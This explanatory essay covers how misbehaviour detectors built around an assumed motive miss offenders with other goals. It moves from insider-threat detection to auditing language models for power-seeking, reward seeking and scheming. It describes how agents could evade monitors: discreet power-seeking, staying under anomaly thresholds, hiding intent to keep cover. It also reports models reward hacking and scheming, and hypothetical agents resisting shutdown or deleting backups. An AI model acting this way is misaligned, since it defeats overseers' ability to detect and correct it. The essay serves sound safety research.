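# Why misbehaviour detectors built on an assumed motive can miss agents with unusual goals

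## What it means for a detector to assume a motive

A misbehaviour detector is any procedure, human or automatic, that gives each case a suspicion score and flags the cases that score above a threshold. Banks use detectors on transactions to find fraud, government agencies use them on staff records to find spies, and AI companies use them on the behaviour of their own systems. The people who build a detector have to choose which signals affect the score, and very often they choose by imagining an offender who wants a certain thing and would leave certain traces in getting it.

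A check for unexplained wealth compares an employee's spending and assets with his known income, and reviewers look into any gap. It assumes that spies sell secrets and that the money shows. A CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in 1994 had reportedly taken up to $2.5 million over nine years, which left plenty for such a check to find. But an intelligence analyst who spied for a foreign government for more than sixteen years out of political conviction left almost nothing. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) reports that she owned one modest condominium and said she would have turned down any offer of pay, and it found no credible evidence of payments on anything like the CIA officer's scale. Reviewers could have checked her accounts correctly every year and still cleared her each time.

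### Scores, thresholds and errors

Detectors can be compared by their recall and false positive rate. Suppose a company has 1,010 employees, ten of whom steal data. A detector scores every employee and flags those above a threshold for investigation. It flags six of the ten thieves and 50 of the 1,000 innocent employees. Its *recall*, the share of bad cases that it flags, is 6/10, or 0.6. Its *false positive rate*, the share of innocent cases that it flags, is 50/1,000, or 0.05. If the company lowers the threshold, the detector flags more thieves but also more innocent employees.

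Recall alone is therefore a very poor measure of a detector. Greitzer and Ferryman's *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* describes an observer who answers "yes" at random 80% of the time. He catches 80% of the offenders but also accuses 80% of everyone else. A detector's value depends on the gap between these two rates. Even with a large gap, a small false positive rate can mean that most of the accused are innocent when offenders are rare, as in the imaginary company, where 50 of the 56 people under investigation have done nothing.

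Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with one number, the *AUC* ("area under the curve"). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. More simply, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen thief scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent employee. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The AUC is convenient because it needs no choice of threshold, but it can mislead because it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose one detector ranks half the thieves above every innocent employee and the other half at random, while a second ranks every thief just above three quarters of the innocent employees. Both have an AUC of 0.75. But if the company can investigate only 1% of its innocent employees, the first detector still catches about half the thieves and the second catches none.

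### One night's copying, four detectors

Suppose an engineer stays late and copies several thousand design files to a thumb drive. The FBI's *The Insider Threat*, a brochure for managers, lists needless copying and working odd hours without authorization among the behaviours that may point to a spy. How a detector treats the engineer depends on what its designers assumed about her motive.

A *motive-based detector* uses signals that its designers chose because an agent with one particular motive would produce them. For example, a detector meant to catch engineers who steal company files for money might look for signals such as debts, purchases beyond an engineer's salary, or friendly dinners with a competitor. An engineer who plans to sell the files may well score high. But if she is copying them because she thinks the company is hiding a safety defect, or because she is nosy, her score stays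 low, since her finances look like anybody else's and the score hardly depends on the copying itself.

An *act-based rule* flags a forbidden act whatever the reason for it. If the company bans copying design files to removable drives, the software flags the engineer when she copies one. But she could photograph her screen instead, and the software wouldn't flag her unless a rule covered cameras. Greitzer and Ferryman make this complaint about detectors that match behaviour against a store of known attack signatures. They argue that an attacker can easily vary a known attack, and that such detectors will nearly always miss a completely new one.

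*Anomaly detection* flags cases that are improbable given a *baseline*, a record of normal behaviour. The baseline may come from the engineer's peers or from her own past. If her colleagues copy twenty files a week, all in office hours, several thousand files at night is a clear outlier, even if nobody anticipated the use of thumb drives or her reasons for copying the files. But the same detector will flag a colleague who is backing up his work before a deadline. It can also miss a patient thief because, as Greitzer and Ferryman point out, an insider can stay below the statistical threshold and, over time, train the system to accept increasingly abnormal behaviour as normal.

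A *consistency check* compares an agent's behaviour across situations that should make no difference to it, and flags any differences. Suppose the company keeps identical copies of the design files on two servers, and has told staff that it logs all copying on one of them. An engineer with an ordinary reason for wanting the files has little cause to prefer either server. If she copies them only from the one she believes nobody is watching, that is suspicious whether her motive is greed, anger or love for a foreign agent. The check won't flag an engineer who copies just as freely from the logged server. She might be innocent, or so sure of her cause that she doesn't bother to hide.

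Anomaly detection and consistency checks are *motive-agnostic checks* because their designers chose the signals without assuming what the agent wants. Act-based rules are almost motive-agnostic. They flag an act whatever the motive behind it, but someone first had to think of the act, and people tend to do that by imagining who would want to commit it.

One good reason to build a motive-based detector is that it can give earlier warning. An act-based rule has nothing to flag until the engineer starts copying, while a grievance may be visible long before. Greitzer and Ferryman cite an earlier study of ten insider attacks, nine of which involved serious employment crises. In nearly every case, the attacker had shown signs of disgruntlement months ahead. The sample is small and includes only attacks that somebody noticed, but a warning that comes months early justifies tolerating quite a lot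 of error.

### A matter of degree

These four kinds differ by degree, because every detector assumes something. An anomaly detector assumes that bad behaviour is rare and looks different from good behaviour in whatever data the company collects. A consistency check works only if the agent notices the difference between the situations and cares about it. Neither assumption is about what the agent wants, but both can be wrong.

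The useful test for any single signal is whether an agent with a different aim would produce it too. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, DCSA (2021), tells contractors that insiders' motives may differ but that the indicators are generally consistent. This is the case for watching behaviour, but it holds for some indicators much better than for others. The FBI, for example, lists both needless copying and unexplained affluence. Anyone who wants documents has to get hold of them, but only a thief who is paid for them gets rich. AI theorists call a general version of this idea instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. To the extent that it is true, a detector aimed at the means covers many goals.

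A detector's mathematics does not determine where it falls on the scale. Greitzer and Ferryman describe an experiment on the emails of 167 people, in which software counted words associated with neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness and the researchers looked for statistical outliers. To test whether the method could pick out bad actors, they added writing by six notorious people, including Benedict Arnold and Ted Kaczynski. These six had the highest neuroticism scores, though the researchers acknowledge that the added texts differed from the emails in format and era, which weakens the evidence. The technique is anomaly detection, but the researchers chose the three traits because their theory linked them to insider threats, so a calm, pleasant, conscientious spy would look ordinary. Assuming a personality is not quite the same as assuming a motive, but it fails in the same way.

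An *unusual goal* is one that a detector's designers did not have in mind, and it need not be strange in itself. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) surveys many schemes for classifying insiders. One lists financial, political and personal motivations as the main three, where "personal" mostly means blackmail. Another includes zealots, who think the organization is in the wrong and try to correct it, and browsers, who are too curious. A third includes "proprietors", who are so possessive about the computer systems they manage that they would rather wreck them than hand them over. These motives are all easy to understand, but a wealth check is as poorly suited to detecting the browser or the proprietor as it is to detecting a machine.

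A detector with a longer list of motives catches more misbehaviour, but it also flags more innocent people and can still miss motives that aren't on the list. Counterintelligence agencies already have such lists. ODNI's *Espionage*, a leaflet from the office that oversees US intelligence, warns that the motives for spying are far more complex than greed, and adds anger, financial need, ego and ideology. The FBI's brochure lists eleven personal factors, including marital trouble and a taste for adventure. Each new motive brings new signals, and innocent people show those signals too. The FBI says that many people show some or all of the signs on its lists and that most of them will never commit a crime.

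### What "generalizes" means

A goal is absent from a detector's design if the designers did not think of it when they chose the signals and did not use any examples of it to tune the detector. A detector *generalizes* to the extent that it has good recall on such goals at a fixed false positive rate. If that rate were not fixed, any detector could generalize perfectly by flagging everyone.

A short formula connects this to how many offenders a detector catches in total:

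$$R = \sum_m p_m r_m$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of offenders who have motive $m$, and $r_m$ is the detector's recall on offenders with that motive. The detector's overall recall, $R$, is the sum of each motive's share multiplied by its recall.

The table applies it to two companies. All the figures are invented, and both detectors have the same false positive rate.

| Motive | Share of offenders, company A | Share of offenders, company B | Recall of a motive-based detector | Recall of a motive-agnostic check |
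|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Grievance | 25% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Other | 15% | 70% | 0.05 | 0.5 |

At company A, the motive-based detector catches 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.05 of the offenders, or about 62%. At company B, it catches 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 18.5%. The detector is the same at both companies, so the drop comes from the different mix of offenders. The motive-agnostic check catches 50% at both companies because its recall is the same on every row and the shares add up to one.

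Assuming that offenders want money is risky, but it works at company A, where replacing the motive-based detector with the other one would let more thieves through. If grievance and "other" keep the same proportions to each other as at company A, the two detectors catch equally many offenders when money motivates about 42% of them. Above that share, the motive-based detector catches more.

The flat 0.5 is generous, because motive affects how people behave. A real anomaly detector would probably do better on an angry saboteur who deletes a database than on a careful believer who memorizes one document a day. Nobody directly observes the share of offenders with each motive, either. Companies and governments know the motives of the offenders they have caught, and if they caught them with a wealth check, paid offenders will dominate the record. Similarly, according to one of the schemes that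 Homoliak and colleagues review, the familiar picture of an insider who has little technical skill and seeks personal gain comes from people who got caught, while most of the more capable insiders have not been caught.

How well a detector generalizes depends on its scores in the lower rows of the table. A detector that scores 0.9 on money and 0.05 on "other" generalizes badly even at company A, where its overall record looks excellent, and its owners may not find out until the mix of offenders changes.

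### When the agent is a language model

The same questions come up for AI systems, with "goal" in place of "motive" and no implication that the system feels anything. A language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. In much of this training, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the common version, in which the scores come from a second AI, called the reward model, that developers have trained to imitate human judgement.

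The scores depend on the answers, not the goal behind them. A model that aims to help people and a model that aims only for high scores will give the same answers whenever the most helpful answer also scores highest. Both can pass ordinary safety tests, which mostly check whether a model ever appears to behave badly. Anthropic uses the term *alignment audit* for a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives. Auditors may question the model, search its training data, or examine its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

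An auditor who starts with a list of suspect goals and tests for each is running a motive-based detector. An auditor who first records whatever seems odd and then looks for explanations is doing something much closer to anomaly detection. Either way, the shares in the formula are harder to guess for AI models than for people. Spies and embezzlers have human goals and leave behind trial records and debriefings, while training by reward might produce goals that no person has ever had.

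## Theory: when one assumed motive stands in for many goals

If training can give a model goals that no person has ever had, auditors can't list them all in advance. They may not need to if instrumental convergence holds. The best case for motive-based detection of AI misbehaviour relies on that thesis and takes power to be the means that different goals share. It has four steps:

1. Power, resources and survival are useful for most *final goals*, the things an agent wants for their own sake (the *usefulness* premise).
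2. A capable agent will see this and pursue them (the *foresight* premise).
3. Pursuing them leaves recognisable traces, such as an attempt to copy itself to another machine or to disable a monitor (the *traces* premise).
4. So a detector that looks for those traces also covers goals that nobody listed (the *coverage* conclusion).

### Why power helps with almost anything

The usefulness premise comes largely from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracted these tendencies. The example in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also break into other machines, copy itself and try to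 steal resources, because more resources help with almost any goal.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual form. He first argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system's only goal might be to count grains of sand. He then stated the instrumental convergence thesis more exactly. It holds that certain intermediate goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He also supported the foresight premise that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise what would help it.

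It is hard to say what proportion of goals would lead an agent to want more computers, though the goal of counting sand plausibly would.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used a count instead of examples. They model an agent's world as a finite set of states. The agent's actions move it between states, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate, γ, sets how much weight later rewards get. At 0 only the next state's reward counts, and at 1 only the long-run average reward counts.

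For example, suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. Suppose also that γ is 1, so only the final state matters, and that the four end states have four different rewards, which can be assigned in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of these, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay on. Staying on is usually optimal because it gives the agent more end states to choose from, even though the example doesn't assume that the agent wants to survive.

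Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another. Swapping the rewards between matching states turns every reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set. So among all the rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favour the larger set as the smaller. It follows that when γ is 1, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. In a world with the layout of the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

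They also define the power of a state $s$ as its value averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward, and the fraction puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay forever or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

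How useful this is to a detector's designers depends on the assumptions. The theorems cover finite worlds and optimal policies, but trained systems are rarely optimal. The theorems also require symmetries between options, which an irregular environment may lack. The bias can also vanish for a completely shortsighted agent. In the main example, when γ is 0 and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to head for the larger or the smaller set of options.

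The most important assumption here is that every rearrangement counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. A company that trains a model to fix software isn't picking a reward function at random, so 18 out of 24 doesn't mean its model has a 75% chance of resisting shutdown.

### Would a random agent seek power?

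Some philosophers doubt that the usefulness premise would establish much even if goals were random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. He assumes that no possible world is more likely to please her than any other. A "world" includes Sia's acts as well as their results, so she may simply dislike interrupting her calculation of π to seize a data centre. If her desires are random in this way, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. In a one-off choice between three acts, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each, so she has at most a 50% chance of choosing any one of them, however much power it brings.

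Gallow does find that random agents are biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and towards choices that give them more choices later. The last bias fits well with the theorems, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and she faces the same decision again each time she survives. Most of the plans open to her begin with pulling the trigger, so a random Sia probably pulls it.

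Sharadin raises another objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support his more alarming conclusions. Gallow considers the bias towards preserving desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* presents an argument that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

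In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He compares positions by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. Survival usually fits this description, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get roughly the outcome its death would have produced. If a position expands the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, a random agent is almost certain to choose it.

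Part of the disagreement is about what agents can care about. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's can also care about their own acts. Tarsney accepts that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power wouldn't seek it. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should consider an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents could still tend to seek power on balance. That seems right for a random agent, but perhaps not for a model trained for months to accept oversight.

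Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and for these Tarsney's own result limits the thesis. Suppose an agent must choose between two buttons that affect the chances of four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves each of the others a chance of 1/3. The second lets it raise any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first button, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. The better button therefore depends on the agent's goals, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about. Prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute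 power, because almost any agent would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without using a distribution over goals. It treats possible human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever the agent wants. But it concedes that knowing the direction of a pressure without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". A detector needs the prediction, since its recall depends on what agents actually do.

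### From an incentive to a visible trace

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system with several aims might hold back for the same sort of reason.

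Thorstad, however, mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A detector can rely on a much weaker tendency. It may catch misaligned agents even if they seek only slightly more access than their tasks require, provided that the extra access is visible.

Bostrom warned that convergent reasons for seeking power don't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because a superintelligent agent could think of ways to gain power that don't readily occur to us. Developers could also accidentally make power-seeking harder to detect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how developers who penalise power-seeking whenever they see it may end up rewarding discreet forms of it, or power-seeking in places they don't monitor closely, because it often leads to useful results. A detector whose flags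 are used in training could therefore become less effective over time.

Convergence creates another problem for the coverage conclusion. If resources and information help with almost any goal, they also help with the goals developers intended, so an instrumental signal that covers more goals is more likely to cover innocent ones. A well-behaved coding agent may ask for more memory and wider file access because it needs them to fix the software. Designers can avoid flagging it by restricting the detector to signals that a legitimate task would rarely produce, such as disabling a monitor, but the detector then misses an agent that acquires power through reasonable-looking requests.

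### Goals that escape the detector

The usefulness premise fails for an agent with a short horizon, because power that arrives after its task ends is worthless to it. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, which hoarding resources would delay. Such an agent can still do serious harm. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to chop down trees as quickly as possible where they were plentiful, and then deforested new environments. A coding agent in a similar hurry might delete a hospital's backups to free up disk space. It wouldn't be seeking power over anyone, so a detector for power-seeking probably wouldn't flag it.

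The usefulness premise can hold even for easily satisfied goals. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, as long as checking doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about. The premise fails here only if the agent decides that the tiny extra assurance isn't worth the effort. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares such preferences to human hunger. Redwood doesn't consider them intrinsically dangerous, but warns that developers may set up incentives under which the best way to satisfy them is to get around the developers' control. An agent that wants one particular file to survive might behave perfectly for a year and then sabotage a server when somebody tries to delete the file.

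A goal can also be active in only one context, which mainly undermines the traces premise. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) mentions a model studied at Anthropic that cared about *reward hacking*, getting a high score by cheating, when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. Auditors who only chatted with it would have found nothing. Such a goal can do as much harm as any other, because it may be active in the context where the model has the most access.

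If the agent still has the goal in the other contexts but can't act on it there, it has a reason to gain power everywhere. If the goal switches off completely, there is nothing to detect until it switches back on. We may not be able to tell which is true from the agent's behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris report that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, schemes for animal welfare in some contexts and for harmlessness in others, but they note that it may care about both in all of them.

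The last group of goals concerns how an agent acts, regardless of the outcome. One of Mallen and Shlegeris's examples is a motivation to put a closing bracket after every opening bracket. Power doesn't help an agent follow such a rule, so the usefulness premise fails. If the behaviour is closer to a habit than a plan, the foresight premise fails too. The bracket rule is harmless, but a model with a rule against contradicting users might confirm a doctor's mistaken dose, and the patient could die without the model having pursued anything that looks like power.

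### Betting on reward instead

An auditor could assume that a misaligned model is *reward seeking*, meaning that it acts to score well by whatever process trains or grades it. The argument for this assumption starts from how developers make models, while the argument for power-seeking starts from what most possible goals have in common.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model as a combination of patterns that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's behaviour, strengthens the patterns that lead to high scores. They consider a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests contain errors, and a model whose only goal is to write correct code loses reward on them. Training therefore favours a model whose goal is reward, because it passes those tests anyway. A general goal of getting reward also works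 in unfamiliar tasks, where a collection of narrow habits may not help.

But other motives would also do well in training. An *influence seeker* wants its own patterns to stay in the model that the developers release. A *schemer* has a more distant goal, such as a world full of paperclips, and seeks influence after release as a means to that goal. Both have reason to collect as much reward as they can during training. A mixture of narrow motives can also earn the maximum reward if each motive matches the reward in its own part of training, which is more plausible if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

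One way to tell some of these apart is to credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful.

| Motive | Why it earns high reward in training | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeking | Reward is what it wants | Accepts |
| Influence seeking | Reward helps its patterns survive into the released model | Declines, to keep its cover |
| Scheming | Influence after release would serve its long-term goal | Probably declines |
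| Mixture of narrow motives | Each motive fits part of the training | Depends on which motives the offer triggers |

Mallen and Shlegeris predict the responses of the reward seeker and the influence seeker, and the other two responses follow from their descriptions of the motives. A model with exactly the motives its developers intended would also decline. So the test finds reward seekers well, but it doesn't distinguish a schemer from a well-behaved model. A detector for power-seeking might do better on the schemer, since Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to seek long-term power after release. They expect reward seekers to be somewhat easier to control, because such models are likely to keep following whatever incentives they face.

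A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release, depending on the motive behind it. It also says the model leaves out an important possibility, that an AI system might change its motives by reflecting on them.

If all these motives fit the training, an auditor might judge which is most likely by counting the possible goals of each kind. Vastly more long-term goals could lead a model to scheme than there are versions of wanting reward, so perhaps training is more likely to produce a schemer. Joe Carlsmith discusses this argument at length in his report *Scheming AIs*, and Mallen and Shlegeris list it as one consideration among several. It has the same weakness as the power-seeking theorems, in that training isn't necessarily likely to produce one of these goals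 just because there are many of them.

The other considerations favour different motives. A reward seeker may be faster, since it doesn't have to work out why reward would serve some distant goal. Narrow habits may be faster still. A schemer that does nothing but collect reward during training might turn into a reward seeker, because the rest of its motivation goes unused. Current models still get much of their behaviour from the human text they were first trained on. Many never tried certain kinds of cheating during training, so training couldn't reinforce those kinds.

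*What goals will AIs have?* adds other candidates, including a distorted version of the developers' written instructions and *proxies*, which are goals that correlated with reward in training but do not elsewhere. One kind of proxy would help the power-seeking detector. If training often rewards gaining knowledge or resources, a model might come to pursue them for their own sake, and it would then seek power even if the foresight premise were false.

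### A bet on the distribution of goals

So an assumed motive can stand in for many goals, but how many depends on which goals training produces. Suppose power is useful to 70% of misaligned agents with unlisted goals, 80% of those agents pursue it, and a detector picks up the traces of 75% of those that do. It then catches 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, of the whole group. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The theorems don't provide them, because they count possible reward functions, while the recall formula depends on how common each goal is among agents that people have built.

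Choosing one motive to look for therefore means assuming which goals agents are likely to have. Whether the choice is a good one depends partly on the harm that the designers most want to prevent. An agent can't take over a country without gaining a great deal of power at some point, whatever its reason for doing so, so a detector for power-seeking is a reasonable choice for preventing takeovers if it can recognise the attempt in time. It is a poor choice for preventing deleted backups and mistaken doses, because an agent can cause these with the access it already has.

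## Theory: what anomaly and consistency checks assume instead

A designer who doesn't want to assume power-seeking, or any other motive, can build a detector that flags unusual or inconsistent behaviour. The detector still needs a theory of what a bad agent does, but that theory is easy to miss because the designer never has to write it down.

### The best possible ranking

Suppose a company somehow knew exactly how its honest and dishonest employees behave. Call everything it records about one employee's day $x$. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that an honest employee produces that record, and $p_1(x)$ the probability that a dishonest one does. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which dates from 1933, gives the detector with the highest recall at any fixed false positive rate. As Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe state it in *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2025), the best detector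 flags a case when this ratio is above a threshold:

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

A detector can tolerate only a limited number of false positives, so it matters how much recall each flag adds in return. Suppose employees copy files late at night on 1% of honest days and 20% of dishonest ones. Flagging late-night copying then adds one percentage point to the false positive rate and 20 points to recall. Suppose employees also switch their keyboards to Icelandic on 0.1% of days, whether or not they are honest. Among honest employees, that is ten times rarer than late-night copying, but flagging it catches no more dishonest days than flagging the same number of days at random.

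In practice, nobody knows $p_1$. If offenders have several motives, it is a mixture:

$$p_1(x)=\sum_m p_m\,q_m(x)$$

As in the recall formula, $p_m$ is the share of offenders with motive $m$. The new term, $q_m(x)$, is the probability that an offender with that motive produces the record $x$. A detector for greed gives all the weight to money.

An anomaly detector ignores $p_1$ and ranks cases by how low $p_0$ is. This amounts to treating $p_1$ as flat, as if a bad agent were equally likely to produce any record. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) points out that most work on the subject makes this assumption implicitly, and that the method can perform arbitrarily poorly when bad cases are far from evenly spread and overlap with normal ones. The assumption doesn't have to be exactly right, since the ranking stays the same if thieves behave like a more erratic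 version of honest people. But a thief who wants to keep his job has good reason to choose common behaviour over rare.

### Changing the features changes the suspect

What counts as flat depends on how the designers describe behaviour. Suppose the company records how much data each engineer copies in a day, always between 1 and 1,000 megabytes. One anomaly detector measures the amount in megabytes, and another uses a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same space. The table uses invented figures to show each detector's average suspicion score in three bands, written as the ratio $p_1/p_0$ that its flat assumption implies.

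| Data copied in a day | Share of normal days | Score on the megabyte scale | Score on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 MB | 2% | 0.45 | 16.7 |
| 10–100 MB | 28% | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| 100–1,000 MB | 70% | 1.3 | 0.48 |

On the megabyte scale, an engineer who copies 500 MB looks more suspicious than one who copies 5 MB, even though 70% of normal days fall between 100 and 1,000 MB, because those days are spread so widely that few are near any particular amount. On the logarithmic scale, the engineer who copies 5 MB looks far more suspicious. Both scales contain the same information, but they imply different assumptions about how much a thief takes. A thief who is equally likely to take any number of megabytes takes more than 100 MB about 90% of the time, while a thief whose amounts are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale does so only a third of the time. The company can't learn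 which thief to expect from records of honest engineers.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove a much more general version of this. Many anomaly detectors score a point by its *density*, the amount of probability packed around it. For continuous features, they show how to redescribe the same data so that each point has any positive density we choose, provided the chosen densities all stay above some fixed positive number. With two or more features, we can also swap the densities of a normal case and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Neither change loses information, and the problem remains even if the detector knows $p_0$ perfectly.

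One illustration is a picture made almost entirely of nearly black pixels, with a few white ones. Most people would call the white pixels the anomalies. But they are all almost exactly the same colour, while the dark ones vary, so the two groups have about the same density. A density-based detector flags a particular dark grey instead. Similarly, if a thief does one rare thing in exactly the same way every time, that behaviour may not have a low density.

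Detectors also fail on ordinary data, without the contrived descriptions these proofs rely on. *Deep generative models* learn from a collection of images how probable any new image is. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that these probabilities alone can't identify images like those in the training collection, because models sometimes give higher probabilities to images from a different collection.

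Researchers disagree about why. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the models' estimates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that this conclusion depends on assuming that normal and abnormal images never overlap. That assumption is false for misbehaviour, because an honest engineer and a thief can both copy the same file at the same hour. Both sides agree, however, that no method can guarantee better than chance performance without some assumption about which abnormal cases are relevant, which Zhang and colleagues prove.

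### Learning what bad cases look like

One way to avoid guessing $p_1$ is to learn about it from data. Blanchard and colleagues suppose that a detector has a clean sample of normal cases and a second, unlabelled sample in which a share $\pi$ of the cases are bad. If $p_X$ is the distribution of the unlabelled sample, then

$$\frac{p_X(x)}{p_0(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The left side is how much more common a behaviour is in the mixed sample than in the clean one. It rises whenever the Neyman-Pearson ratio rises, so both rank cases in the same order. The detector can therefore find the best ranking without any labelled thieves or any assumption about their motives.

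This works well if bad cases are fairly common, but it needs a lot of data if they are rare. Suppose ten sessions in a million are bad, and some behaviour is 1,000 times as common in bad sessions as in good ones. That behaviour will be only about 1% more common in the mixed sample than in a clean one. A new project or a software update could easily cause a bigger change. The company also needs a sample it knows is clean, which is difficult to get if it has never caught the kind of offender it worries about.

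Records of known offenders can also help detect offenders of another kind. Kalan and colleagues study how to use plentiful examples of one kind of outlier to detect another kind with few examples. Their method did better with the extra examples when the two kinds were related, and no worse when they weren't. But their error bound includes a term for how badly the ideal detector for the first kind does on the second, and more examples of the first kind can't reduce that term. A company with records of a thousand embezzlers but no ideological spies can't tell whether those records teach it a lot about such spies or very little.

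### A thousand false alarms

Suppose an AI company runs a model in a million sessions, and the model misbehaves in ten of them. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags nine of the bad sessions. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. So fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions involves misbehaviour, even though the detector would look excellent in most tests.

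The odds that a flagged session is bad are the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. Here the odds before the flag are about 1 to 100,000 and the ratio is 900, so the odds after the flag are about 9 to 1,000. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about nine in a million.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small site that produced a million log entries a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected the person checking them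 to soon stop paying attention.

The problem affects every kind of detector, including one that looks for greed, but it is worse for anomaly detection. Honest people do many unusual things, and in a million sessions a one-in-a-thousand event happens about a thousand times. When Axelsson compared published results with his requirement, all the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, though he could find only one usable report on them. The best detectors that matched known attack signatures came close to the requirement, but their recall fell sharply on attacks they hadn't seen before.

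Tests may also overstate how well anomaly detectors work in practice. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) notes that in some standard datasets more than half of the test data is a single stretch marked as anomalous, while in most real settings anomalies are very rare.

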